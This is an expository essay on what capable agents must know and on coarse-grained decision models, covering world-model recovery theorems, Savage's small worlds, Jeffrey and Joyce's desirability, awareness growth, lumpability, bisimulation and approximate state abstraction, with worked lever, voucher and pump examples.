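*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have kept certain distinctions if it sees the full state of the world and does well on every goal in a large set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. In both proofs, the agent chooses between two ways of succeeding, and its choices show what it knows.

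A robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability 0.7 on each pull. Its goal is to predict whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times in ten pulls, then pull the lever ten times and have the prediction come true. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A robot that always makes the better choice therefore predicts "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more.

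An observer who gives the robot the goal for every k can find this switch and estimate the probability from it. To compute Nayebi's estimate, the observer counts the values of k for which the robot picks "more than k", subtracts one half, and divides by the number of pulls. For this robot, the estimate is 0.65 with ten pulls and 0.695 with a hundred.

Real agents make some wrong bets, and Nayebi uses regret to limit how many. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose the better bet succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m, where m is the margin. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w loses 2mw in its chance of success. Dividing by the best possible chance gives

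regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 0.05, the agent bets wrongly with probability 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. It succeeds 71.25% of the time, when it could have succeeded 75% of the time. With a margin of 0.01, an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of only about 0.04, so we can't infer anything from low regret about bets that are close to even.

This identity leads to a bound on the error in the recovered transition model, the table of probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Choose any cut-off γ between 0 and 1/2, and let r be the agent's regret averaged over all these goals, for every transition and every k. Then

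average error ≤ t/√n + r/c + terms of order 1/n,

where n is the number of attempts, t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The t/√n term covers the values of k at which the margin is below γ. They all lie close to the switch, and their number grows only as √n, so they make up a shrinking share of the total. At every other value of k, the identity limits the wrong-bet probability to the regret divided by c, which gives the r/c term.

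With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the first main term falls from 0.173 for a hundred attempts to 0.017 for ten thousand, while the second stays at 0.075. Since c is always below 1, the bound never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are. An agent can have a low average regret and still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

Richens and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring more of the agent. For every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in each transition probability P is then at most

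√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, with n = 101 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.066, and it falls towards zero as n grows. The two sets of assumptions compare as follows:

| | Richens and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The full state | The full state or only part of it |
| How it chooses | Deterministically | Possibly at random |
| How well it must do | Close to the best on every goal up to a given length | Low regret on average over a set of test goals |
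| What an observer can recover | Each transition probability | Transition probabilities on average; with partial observation, forecasts of observations |

Requiring an agent to do well on average is more realistic than requiring it to do well on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals. Their theorem gives no guarantee for such agents. Even so, the average error of the world models the researchers recovered from the agents fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the goal length the agent could handle with low average regret.

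### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about a partially observed world. We can't in general infer hidden transition probabilities from good performance, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends Richens and colleagues' approach to this setting, but Nayebi notes that its goals are fully observed. Nayebi instead considers only forecasts of what the agent would observe. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the observations will fall in the set. The same identity limits the agent's wrong bets on every test whose odds are not close to even.

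Such bets show which result the agent treats as more likely, but not how likely. Nayebi proves this with a world in which a hidden coin toss has already settled whether the agent will see only 0s or only 1s from now on. The best bet on every test is the same whether the probability of 0s is 0.6 or 0.9. An observer can recover the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with known odds, and varying those odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this limit is 0.0225, which means a typical error of up to 0.15.

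Nayebi's result about memory doesn't depend on lotteries. A robot might step out of a lift onto one of two floors that look the same. On one floor the kitchen is open three days in four, and on the other one day in four. The robot pressed the button for its floor but doesn't remember which one. It must bet on the kitchen the same way on both floors, so its probabilities of choosing the worse bet on each floor add up to 1. Averaged over the floors, it succeeds half the time instead of three times in four, a regret of 1/3.

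More generally, suppose an agent stores two histories as the same memory, although a test has a margin of at least γ in one direction after the first history and in the opposite direction after the second. The agent's regret on that test, averaged over the two histories, is at least c/2. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can merge histories that the tests separate. Suppose an evaluator draws pairs of histories and tests at random. If the agent's average regret is 0.05 and γ is 0.25, at most 15% of draws can combine a merged pair with a test that separates it.

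Nayebi also shows that if two agents approach zero regret on the same tests, and neither keeps distinctions that the tests don't require, they group histories in the same way, though they may label the groups differently. This holds only if the tests detect every relevant difference and the agents have enough memory, which the robots ordering spare parts lacked.

### Distinctions that no task tests

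These theorems apply only to distinctions that affect success on the tasks. If nobody asks the robot about the kitchen, it can forget its floor without incurring any regret. A test that is too predictable may not require a distinction either. If the kitchen is open on almost every visit, a robot that always bets on "open" does well without remembering anything, so Nayebi assumes that clear cases of both kinds are reasonably common. To find out whether an agent will cope with new goals, an evaluator has to include tests that depend on the distinctions those goals require. The forager's grouping of mushrooms as safe or poisonous, for example, would have passed every test until the dealer arrived.

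Even the demanding standard of Richens and colleagues can miss rare events. Suppose an action causes a fire with probability 0.001. For an agent that is optimal on all goals of up to 101 steps, their bound allows an error of about 0.0045 in this probability, so it doesn't rule out a recovered model in which the fire is impossible.

One-step goals require very little knowledge of probabilities. A robot that has to open a door with a single pull needs to know only which of two levers is more likely to open it. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal performance on all such goals puts no useful bound on any single transition probability. Longer goals do provide a useful bound, because the agent has to compare how often a lever works with a set number of successes. A lottery with known odds allows a similar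 comparison in one step, so the length of the goals matters less than what the agent has to compare.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent "contains a model" in the sense that an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean the agent uses those probabilities to plan. The recovered model also uses the observer's variables, because the observer poses every goal in terms of particular states and actions. The agent may represent the same world with quite different variables, which the recovered probabilities don't reveal.

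## Savage's small worlds: simplifying the outcomes of a choice

An observer who infers an agent's probabilities from its bets usually assumes that a win is worth the same whichever event produces it. This assumption can fail when a model simplifies the outcomes of a choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first edition 1954) gives the example of Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each of these outcomes is itself a gamble, though the simplest analysis treats all three as sure enjoyments. The convertible is fragile and will be worth buying only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money, and he would be glad to have bought either if prices rose sharply.

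Savage calls the full description the grand world. In principle a person makes only one decision there, which is how to live. Any decision we write down is a small world, a coarse-graining of the grand one. Its outcomes are really grand-world acts, such as owning a convertible, whose results depend on details the small world omits. The economist Dietrich describes an ideal that small worlds fall short of, in which outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters and states capture everything that influences those outcomes.

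### A voucher worth more in the rain

Suppose rain and sunshine each have probability 0.5, and a taxi voucher is worth 3 in rain and 1 in sunshine, or 2 on average. The small world has a single outcome called "voucher". A ticket that pays a voucher if it rains has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a ticket that pays a voucher if the sun shines has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who thinks a voucher is always worth 2 can explain the rain ticket's value only by supposing that the agent gives rain a probability of 0.75.

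Nayebi's method of comparing a bet with lotteries of known odds gives the same figure. A lottery that pays a voucher with probability q, whatever the weather, is worth 2q, so the agent is indifferent between it and the rain ticket when q is 0.75.

For the general formula, let g and h be two prizes, with h the better on average, and let B be an event such as rain. A ticket pays h if B occurs and g otherwise. With true probabilities P, its expected utility is

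E(g) + P(B) × E(h − g | B),

where E(h − g | B) is the average advantage of h over g when B occurs. A model that gives each prize a constant utility, equal to its average, and gives B the probability Q(B) values the same ticket at

E(g) + Q(B) × E(h − g).

The two are equal when

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

The implied probability of an event is therefore too high if the better prize has a larger advantage than usual when the event occurs. With a voucher as h and nothing as g, the formula gives 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75.

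Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if choices in it satisfy his axioms of coherent preference. It is a microcosm if the probabilities and utilities implied by those choices also match those of the grand world. He proved that the utilities always match, because each prize's average utility in the grand world serves as its utility in any pseudo-microcosm, but the probabilities can differ. In his example, every point in a square is equally likely, and the small world records only horizontal position. If the prize is worth x at a distance x from the left edge, the right half of the square has a true probability of 0.5 but an implied probability of 0.75.

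Some simplifications don't even produce coherent choices. Suppose the prize is an umbrella that the winner has to carry all day, worth 3 in rain and −1 in sunshine. The formula gives rain an implied "probability" of 1.5. Savage's axioms exclude this case by requiring that if one prize is better than another overall, it is also better given any event that can occur. They also require that the agent's choices rank events by likelihood in the same way whatever the prize is. Suppose ice creams are worth 1 in rain and 3 in sunshine. An agent would rather bet on rain when the prize is vouchers, but on sunshine when the prize is ice creams, and no single probability of rain would explain both preferences.

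### Right choices from a wrong probability

As long as the tickets pay vouchers, the figure of 0.75 does no harm, because the probability is too high, the voucher's utility in rain is too low, and the two errors cancel. They still cancel after some kinds of learning. Suppose a forecast doubles the odds of rain and gives no other information about the voucher's worth. The true odds become 2 to 1 and the implied odds 6 to 1. The rain ticket is now worth 2 and the sunshine ticket 1/3, also a ratio of 6 to 1.

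Cash is different if it is worth the same in any weather:

| Bet | True expected utility | Calculated with 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher if it rains | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Voucher if the sun shines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win 1 in rain, lose 2 in sunshine | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lose 1 in rain, win 2 in sunshine | 0.5 | −0.25 |

An agent that used 0.75 for cash bets would take the losing bet and refuse the winning one. It would accept any bet on rain whose possible loss was less than three times the possible gain, but such a bet is worth taking only if the loss is smaller than the gain. The rule for a single choice doesn't detect this error, because it tests how a model groups states and takes the probabilities as given.

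A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm only if the expected advantage of one prize over another is the same given each event that can occur. Savage's clearest case is a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. The number drawn normally has no bearing on what a car or $1,000 is worth to a person, so choices among lottery tickets reveal the right probabilities.

Containing two prizes of different but constant worth is also enough to make a pseudo-microcosm a microcosm. Adding cash prizes to the voucher example would expose the problem, since the agent would be indifferent between winning cash on rain and on sunshine but would still prefer to win vouchers on rain. However, to know that cash has constant worth, we have to consider everything in the grand world that might affect its worth, and a small world is supposed to spare us that work. Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a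 pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, but he called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere.

Theories that don't use probabilities face this difficulty too. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, objects to critics who fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world decisions while praising a rival theory for how it handles small-world ones.

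### Values that don't depend on how outcomes are divided

People only ever face small-world decisions, so Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that a theory of choice must handle them correctly. Savage's rule multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome in that state. Joyce points out that it is sure to be right only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. He builds instead on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who assigned a desirability to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent does. The desirability of a proposition X is an average over the ways in which X could be true:

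des(X) = Σ prob(E | X) × des(X and E),

where E runs over any set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The answer is the same whichever set we use, a property called partition invariance.

Suppose a voucher is worth 3 in rain and 0 in sunshine, and each is equally likely. Splitting the proposition that the agent holds the voucher into these two cases gives it a desirability of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. If half of all rain is heavy, and the voucher is worth 5 in heavy rain and 1 in light rain, the finer split also gives 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.5. Because "voucher and rain" and "voucher and sunshine" have separate desirabilities, the agent doesn't need to distort the probability of rain. The agreement between the coarse and fine calculations depends on taking averages. An agent that judged gambles by their worst outcome would rate equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 at 0, but it would rate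 the same gamble at 0.5 if it first merged the two lower outcomes into their average.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the desirability of a coarse outcome depends partly on probabilities. If a forecast makes heavy rain three times as likely as light rain, the desirability of "voucher and rain" rises from 3 to 4, even though the agent's tastes haven't changed. An agent that had stored the 3 as a fixed payoff would now undervalue the ticket.

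Jeffrey's theory also leaves an agent's probabilities partly undetermined by its preferences. We can set the desirability of the agent's overall prospects to zero. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that we can then replace prob(X) with prob(X) × (1 + c × des(X)), and des(X) with des(X) × (1 + c)/(1 + c × des(X)), without changing any preference, provided that 1 + c × des(X) stays safely above zero for every X. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely and have desirabilities of −0.5 and 0.5. With c = 1, their probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75 and their desirabilities −2 and 2/3. Both descriptions fit the agent's preferences, so an observer can't tell from those preferences whether the agent thinks rain has a 50% or a 25% chance.

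Savage avoids this ambiguity by assuming that some options are equally desirable in all circumstances and that the agent can rank every assignment of outcomes to states. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that the agent must then rank options it considers impossible, such as deciding by a coin toss whether a nuclear attack takes place. Joyce keeps Jeffrey's account of preference and adds separate axioms about which propositions the agent is more confident in. Together with two conditions linking confidence to preference, these axioms determine a single probability function. An observer then needs evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as its choices. Joyce thinks this is right, because a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

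Joyce rejects Jeffrey's original rule for choosing actions, which treats an act as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind an open box containing a thousand. Jeffrey's rule recommends leaving the thousand because doing so is evidence that the million is there, even though it can't affect what is in the closed box. Joyce therefore replaces the probability of each state given the act with the probability the state would have if the agent performed the act. He makes the same replacement when averaging over the details inside each state, which preserves partition invariance. The agent now needs beliefs about what its acts would cause, and Joyce holds that these beliefs are not reducible to ordinary conditional probabilities. In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) tries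 to meet Joyce's demand for a theory of small-world decisions by adding causal models to a theory by David Lewis.

### Adding detail to a model

An agent may also discover possibilities that its model left out. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't represent this, because it only rules out or reweights possibilities the agent already had. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for updating beliefs when possibilities are added. In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, five new states are added to the original four. If it discovers a third act instead, each original state splits in two, giving eight.

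Their rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old states fixed. Suppose four states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent gives a total of 0.2 to five new ones. The old probabilities all shrink by a fifth, to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If the agent only splits the old states into parts, the parts of each state share its original probability.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences. When a new consequence appears, the agent must keep its ranking of any two acts that differ only on old states, and its ranking of lotteries over old prizes. The ratio of two states' probabilities is the rate at which the agent will give up utility in one for utility in the other. If its preferences over such exchanges don't change, neither does the ratio. The rule doesn't determine the probability of the new states. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory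 doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with either.

The rule preserves probability ratios even when they are wrong. An agent that had assigned rain a probability of 0.75 would keep its odds of 3 to 1 after discovering new acts. To correct those odds, it would have to split "voucher" into a voucher in rain and a voucher in sunshine, but Karni and Vierø's model only adds consequences and never splits existing ones.

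Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even an agent with sensible starting probabilities may rationally break the rule. In one of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and then it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You think easy language is more likely because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you first thought the two genres equally likely. If you give easy language a probability of 0.8, and thrillers a probability of 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The relative probabilities of the old possibilities have changed even though you only split them.

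In another example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning you a surprise party. Suppose you first gave an affair a probability of 0.9 and innocent friendship 0.1, and you now give the party 0.6. Even if you split the remaining 0.4 in the old 9-to-1 ratio, an affair falls to 0.36 and friendship, with or without a party, rises to 0.64.

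A defender of the rule could say that in such cases the agent's awareness first grows as the rule requires, and the agent then learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt this learning, since the agent receives no new evidence. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates revising the set of possibilities from extending beliefs to the new set, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

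A weaker principle would keep the old probabilities only conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. The party example satisfies this principle because the remaining 0.4 is still divided 9 to 1. The film example violates it because splitting the old possibilities adds nothing outside them, so the principle would require every old probability to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that Karni and Vierø's rule is reasonable when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. For instance, realising that tonight's film could be a drama gives you no reason to change the relative odds of French and German.

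The agent's choices can change even when the ratios between the probabilities of old states stay fixed. Chambers and Hayashi's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2018) shows that in Karni and Vierø's model, discovering new consequences can reverse preferences between available actions in any way. Suppose one act was better than another by 1 on average. The agent then discovers a possible harm and gives a probability of 0.2 to new states in which the first act is worse by 10, while keeping the ratios between old states the same. The first act is now worse by 1.2 on average.

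## A pump with a hidden crack: merging states over time

When an agent makes a long series of choices, a coarse model must also predict how the world moves from one group of states to another. Consider a pump that can be healthy, cracked or failed. At each step the agent either runs the pump or repairs it. Running a healthy or cracked pump earns 1, even if the pump fails during that run. During a run, a healthy pump cracks with probability 0.1, and a cracked one fails with probability 0.5. A repair earns 0 and leaves the pump healthy, but a failed pump can't be repaired and earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The agent can see whether the pump has failed, but not whether it is cracked. Since healthy and cracked pumps also earn the same per run, it seems natural to merge them into a single state, "working".

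### When merged states still form a chain

Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call a Markov chain lumpable for a given grouping if, wherever the chain starts, the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities. Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
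| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can merge into "bad weather", because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. Nice days and snow can't merge into "no rain", because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but follows snow with probability 1/4.

The general test is whether all members of a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. This is necessary because the chain might start in any single member. It is sufficient because the past affects only how likely each member of the current group is, and averaging equal probabilities gives the same result whatever the weights.

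When the test fails, the chance of moving to a given group can depend on earlier groups as well as the current one. The first day without rain after a rainy day is equally likely to be nice or snowy, so the chance of rain the next day is 3/8. If the second day is also without rain, it is four times as likely to be snowy as nice, and the chance of rain the day after falls to 3/10. According to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (Geiger, 2022), most groupings have this problem. If we fixed a grouping and drew the transition probabilities at random, the chain would almost surely not be lumpable, unless the grouping merged everything or nothing.

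A chain is weakly lumpable if the groups form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. Peng (1996) restates Kemeny and Snell's test for this, which applies to chains that can get from any state to any other. When the chain starts in its long-run distribution, the probabilities for the next group, given any sequence of groups so far, must depend only on the last group. The "no rain" grouping fails this test too, because the two sequences we just saw both end in "no rain" but give different chances of rain.

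The pump fails the strong test, because a healthy pump never fails on its next run and a cracked one fails half the time. But if the agent always runs the pump, merging healthy and cracked into "working" is valid for at least one starting distribution. Suppose the pump is healthy with probability 0.8 and cracked with probability 0.2. After a run, it is healthy with probability 0.72, cracked with probability 0.18 and failed with probability 0.1. Among pumps that still work, the ratio of healthy to cracked is still 4 to 1, so "working" leads to "failed" with probability 0.1 on every run, whatever has happened before.

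### What the crack costs

An agent that can see cracks should run a healthy pump and repair a cracked one. Let H and C be the values of having a healthy and a cracked pump under this policy. Then

H = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9H + 0.1C) and C = 0.9H,

which gives H = 1/0.109, or about 9.17, and C of about 8.26. Running the cracked pump once more before returning to this policy would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 8.26 = 4.72.

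An agent that knows only that the pump is working, and remembers nothing, has to treat every working pump alike. If it always repairs, it earns nothing. If it always runs the pump, then

C = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5C, so C = 1.82, and
H = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9H + 0.1 × 1.82), so H = 6.12.

Choosing at random doesn't help. Repairing with probability 0.1 at each step, for example, lowers the value to 6.06. An agent without memory therefore loses 9.17 − 6.12 = 3.05 from coarse-graining.

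Memory recovers a little of this. Suppose the agent starts with a healthy pump and repairs it after every three runs:

| | Healthy | Cracked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one run | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After two runs | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| After three runs | 0.729 | 0.151 | 0.12 |

The three runs earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.95 = 2.67. The repair takes the fourth step, after which the pump is healthy again with probability 0.88. The value V of this schedule therefore satisfies

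V = 2.67 + 0.9⁴ × 0.88 × V,

which gives V = 6.32. Other schedules do worse:

| Runs between repairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | No repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a healthy pump | 5.26 | 6.18 | 6.32 | 6.31 | 6.27 | 6.12 |

No other use of memory can beat 6.32. As long as the pump works, the agent's history gives no evidence about its condition beyond the number of runs since the last repair. Histories with the same count give the same forecasts, so they form one predictive state, which the next section explains. Counting recovers only 0.19 of the 3.05 loss because the count is weak evidence of a crack. A pump that still works after three runs is cracked with probability 0.17, and this probability never exceeds 0.2 however long the agent waits. A crack detector could add at most the other 2.86. If pumps always cracked on their tenth run, counting would recover the whole loss.

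Good predictions can hide this loss. Suppose a designer fits a merged model to old pumps that have run for a long time without repair. Four in five of those still working are healthy, so the model gives "working" a failure probability of 0.1 per run and a value of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Both figures are exactly right as long as the agent only runs the pump. Repairing an old pump once and running it ever after is worth 0.9 × 6.12 = 5.51, but the model values this at only 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, because in the model a repair leaves a working pump in the same state and brings no reward. The model is wrong here because the repair changes the 4-to-1 mix of healthy and cracked pumps it depends on. Weak lumpability is therefore a poor guarantee for an agent, because the agent's own actions can change the distribution that weak lumpability requires.

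### Adding actions and rewards

The corresponding condition for a decision process is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it so that two states may share a group only if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group. This extends lumpability for Markov chains by adding actions and rewards. States in a group can still have different probabilities of moving to individual states. If a crack could be on the left or the right of the pump, with equal effects on reward and failure, the agent could merge the left-crack and right-crack states even though a left crack never becomes a right one.

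A bisimulation loses nothing. To prove this, write r(s, a) for the reward and P(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities, and let V_k(s) be the best expected discounted reward with k steps left. With no steps left, it is zero everywhere, so all members of a group have the same value. Now suppose the members of each group have the same value with k − 1 steps left. Taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is worth

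r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over next states. Since V_{k−1} is constant within each group, we can collect the sum group by group, and it then depends only on the probability of moving to each group. These probabilities and the reward are the same for every member of s's group. Every action is therefore worth the same in all of them, and so is the best action. The merged model gives the same values at every stage, so its best policy is also best in the full process. If the process never ends, the rewards after step k shrink towards zero as k grows, because of the discount, and the conclusion still holds.

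In *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, Xin Li (2026) proves a version in which costs and transitions may change over time, and warns that the equalities must hold for every action, including those the agent never takes. For example, healthy and cracked pumps respond identically to a repair, so an agent that only ever repaired its pump would have no evidence against merging the two states.

The theorem also covers agents whose goals may change. If a grouping is lumpable under every action, it loses nothing for any goal whose rewards depend only on the action and the group. A designer can then merge states before knowing the goal, as long as each action's reward will be the same for every state in a group.

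Without some such condition on rewards, lumpability guarantees very little. A model that puts every state in one group is always lumpable, because every state leads back to that group, but it is usually useless. *Lecture 9. Lumpability (Metastability) and MNcut* (Yao, Cheng and Qin, 2011) gives a less trivial case, a walker that moves at random along a row of squares, one square at a time. Grouping the squares into odd and even is lumpable because the walker alternates between them. But if the row has eight squares and an agent earns 1 for saying which half the walker is in, knowing whether the square is odd or even hardly helps. Grouping the squares by half would always give the answer, but it isn't lumpable, because the walker can cross to the other half in one move from square 4 but not from square 1.

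Lumpability is also not necessary for choosing well. Suppose each repair costs 4. Repairing a cracked pump and then always running it is worth 0.9 × 6.12 − 4 = 1.51, less than the 1.82 from running it without repair. The agent should now run every working pump, so merging healthy and cracked pumps loses nothing, although their dynamics differ as much as before.

### Matching actions as well as states

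Bisimulation compares states under the same action, so it can keep apart states that are alike in every way that matters. Suppose an agent maintains two pumps and can see their condition. "Only the left pump is cracked" and "only the right pump is cracked" are mirror images, but the action "repair the left pump" helps only in the first. A homomorphism of decision processes can merge the two states. It maps states to coarse states and, separately for each state, maps the available actions to coarse actions, so that rewards and transitions match. Both repairs can then become "repair the cracked pump". Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general method for shrinking decision processes with such maps.

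Ten pumps, each healthy, cracked or failed, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. If the pumps are identical, the agent only needs to track how many are in each condition, which leaves 66 states. The agent can act on a plan for the coarse process as long as it can translate "repair a cracked pump" into an action on a particular pump.

Work on homomorphisms usually assumes that the coarse problem is a Markov decision process. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that dropping this assumption can make the coarse problem much smaller. The groupings must then preserve something other than the dynamics.

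### From keeping the model to keeping the best action

The strict-to-loose ranking of groupings by Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) has five types, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, set out what each one guarantees for planning and learning. The ranking uses action values. An action's value in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking it once and then following some policy. Its optimal value assumes the best policy afterwards. Each type of grouping in the table also belongs to every type below it:

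| What members of a group share | Planning with the merged model | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy, but the value estimates may not converge |
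| Best action only | Can find a worse policy | Can converge to a worse policy |

Q-learning needs no model. The agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and, after each step, moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the fourth row, the estimates converge if the agent explores with a fixed policy.

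The last row can fail because choosing well in one state may require knowing how much other states are worth. If repairs cost 4, running the pump is best whether or not it is cracked. Suppose a shop first offers the agent either a healthy pump or a cracked pump plus a payment of 1. Choosing the healthy pump is worth 0.9 × 6.12 = 5.51, and choosing the cracked one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.82 = 2.64. The best policy is to take the healthy pump and then always run it, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish between working pumps after leaving the shop. But in a merged model, both choices lead to "working", so the cracked pump looks better by exactly 1, whatever value the model gives that group. Q-learning ends up with the same preference, because both choices draw on the same estimate for "working". Neither more experience nor a different weighting of healthy and cracked pumps in the merged model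 changes this. The fourth type of grouping rules out this merger, because a healthy pump is worth 6.12 and a cracked one 1.82.

Walsh and colleagues' counterexample is a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Grouping states by their optimal action values requires keeping the colour and both coordinates, so the number of states grows in proportion to d. Grouping by best action and its value can drop the colour. Grouping by best action alone keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with the resulting model gives a policy that is not optimal in the full grid. Walsh and colleagues therefore recommend grouping by best action and its value, as the smallest of the groupings that are safe for planning. Finding such a grouping generally requires solving the full problem first, so they suggest finding it on a few source tasks and reusing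 it on related ones.

In *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, Cao and Zhou (2024) propose keeping only the differences between action values. These determine the best action and how much the agent loses by choosing another. They cite a study of hospital discharge, where the order patients should leave in depends on how much another day in hospital would change each patient's risk of readmission, rather than on the risk itself.

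Cao and Zhou's type lies between keeping all optimal action values and keeping only the best action. A grouping can be of this type without being of the fourth type in the table, and vice versa. Suppose a pump at one site brings in a subsidy of 1 per step whatever the agent does, even after the pump fails. Every action value there is 10 higher than at an unsubsidised site, but the differences between actions are the same, so Cao and Zhou's grouping can merge the two sites. The fourth type cannot, because the best action has a different value at each site. If the agent first had to choose a site, a merged model would fail as it did in the shop. Cao and Zhou say that their groupings are not safe for planning with a merged model. Their method first estimates the differences, using value estimates based on the full state, and then discards detail.

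### How small errors grow

In most real problems no two states are exactly alike, so exact groupings merge nothing. The obvious remedy is to merge states that are nearly alike, but a small difference at each step can add up over a long horizon. Suppose one pump never fails and another fails with probability 0.001 per run, with no repairs available:

| Discount factor | Pump that never fails | Pump that sometimes fails |
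|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 |

Here 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon of 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. With a longer horizon, the pump has more time to fail, and each failure loses more future reward. The gap in value therefore grows with the square of the horizon, as long as failures remain unlikely within it.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the loss when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, an agent that plans with the merged model loses at most

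2ε/(1 − γ)².

Their proof has three steps. First, each merged action value is an average over states that differ by at most ε. The resulting error recurs at every planning step, so the merged values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. Next, the agent may overrate the action it takes and underrate the best one, each by up to that amount, so one choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Finally, the agent can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

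An agent usually can't compute optimal action values before solving the problem, so Abel and colleagues also consider states whose rewards, and whose probabilities of moving to each group, differ by at most ε. For a process with N states, their bound is

2ε × (1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³.

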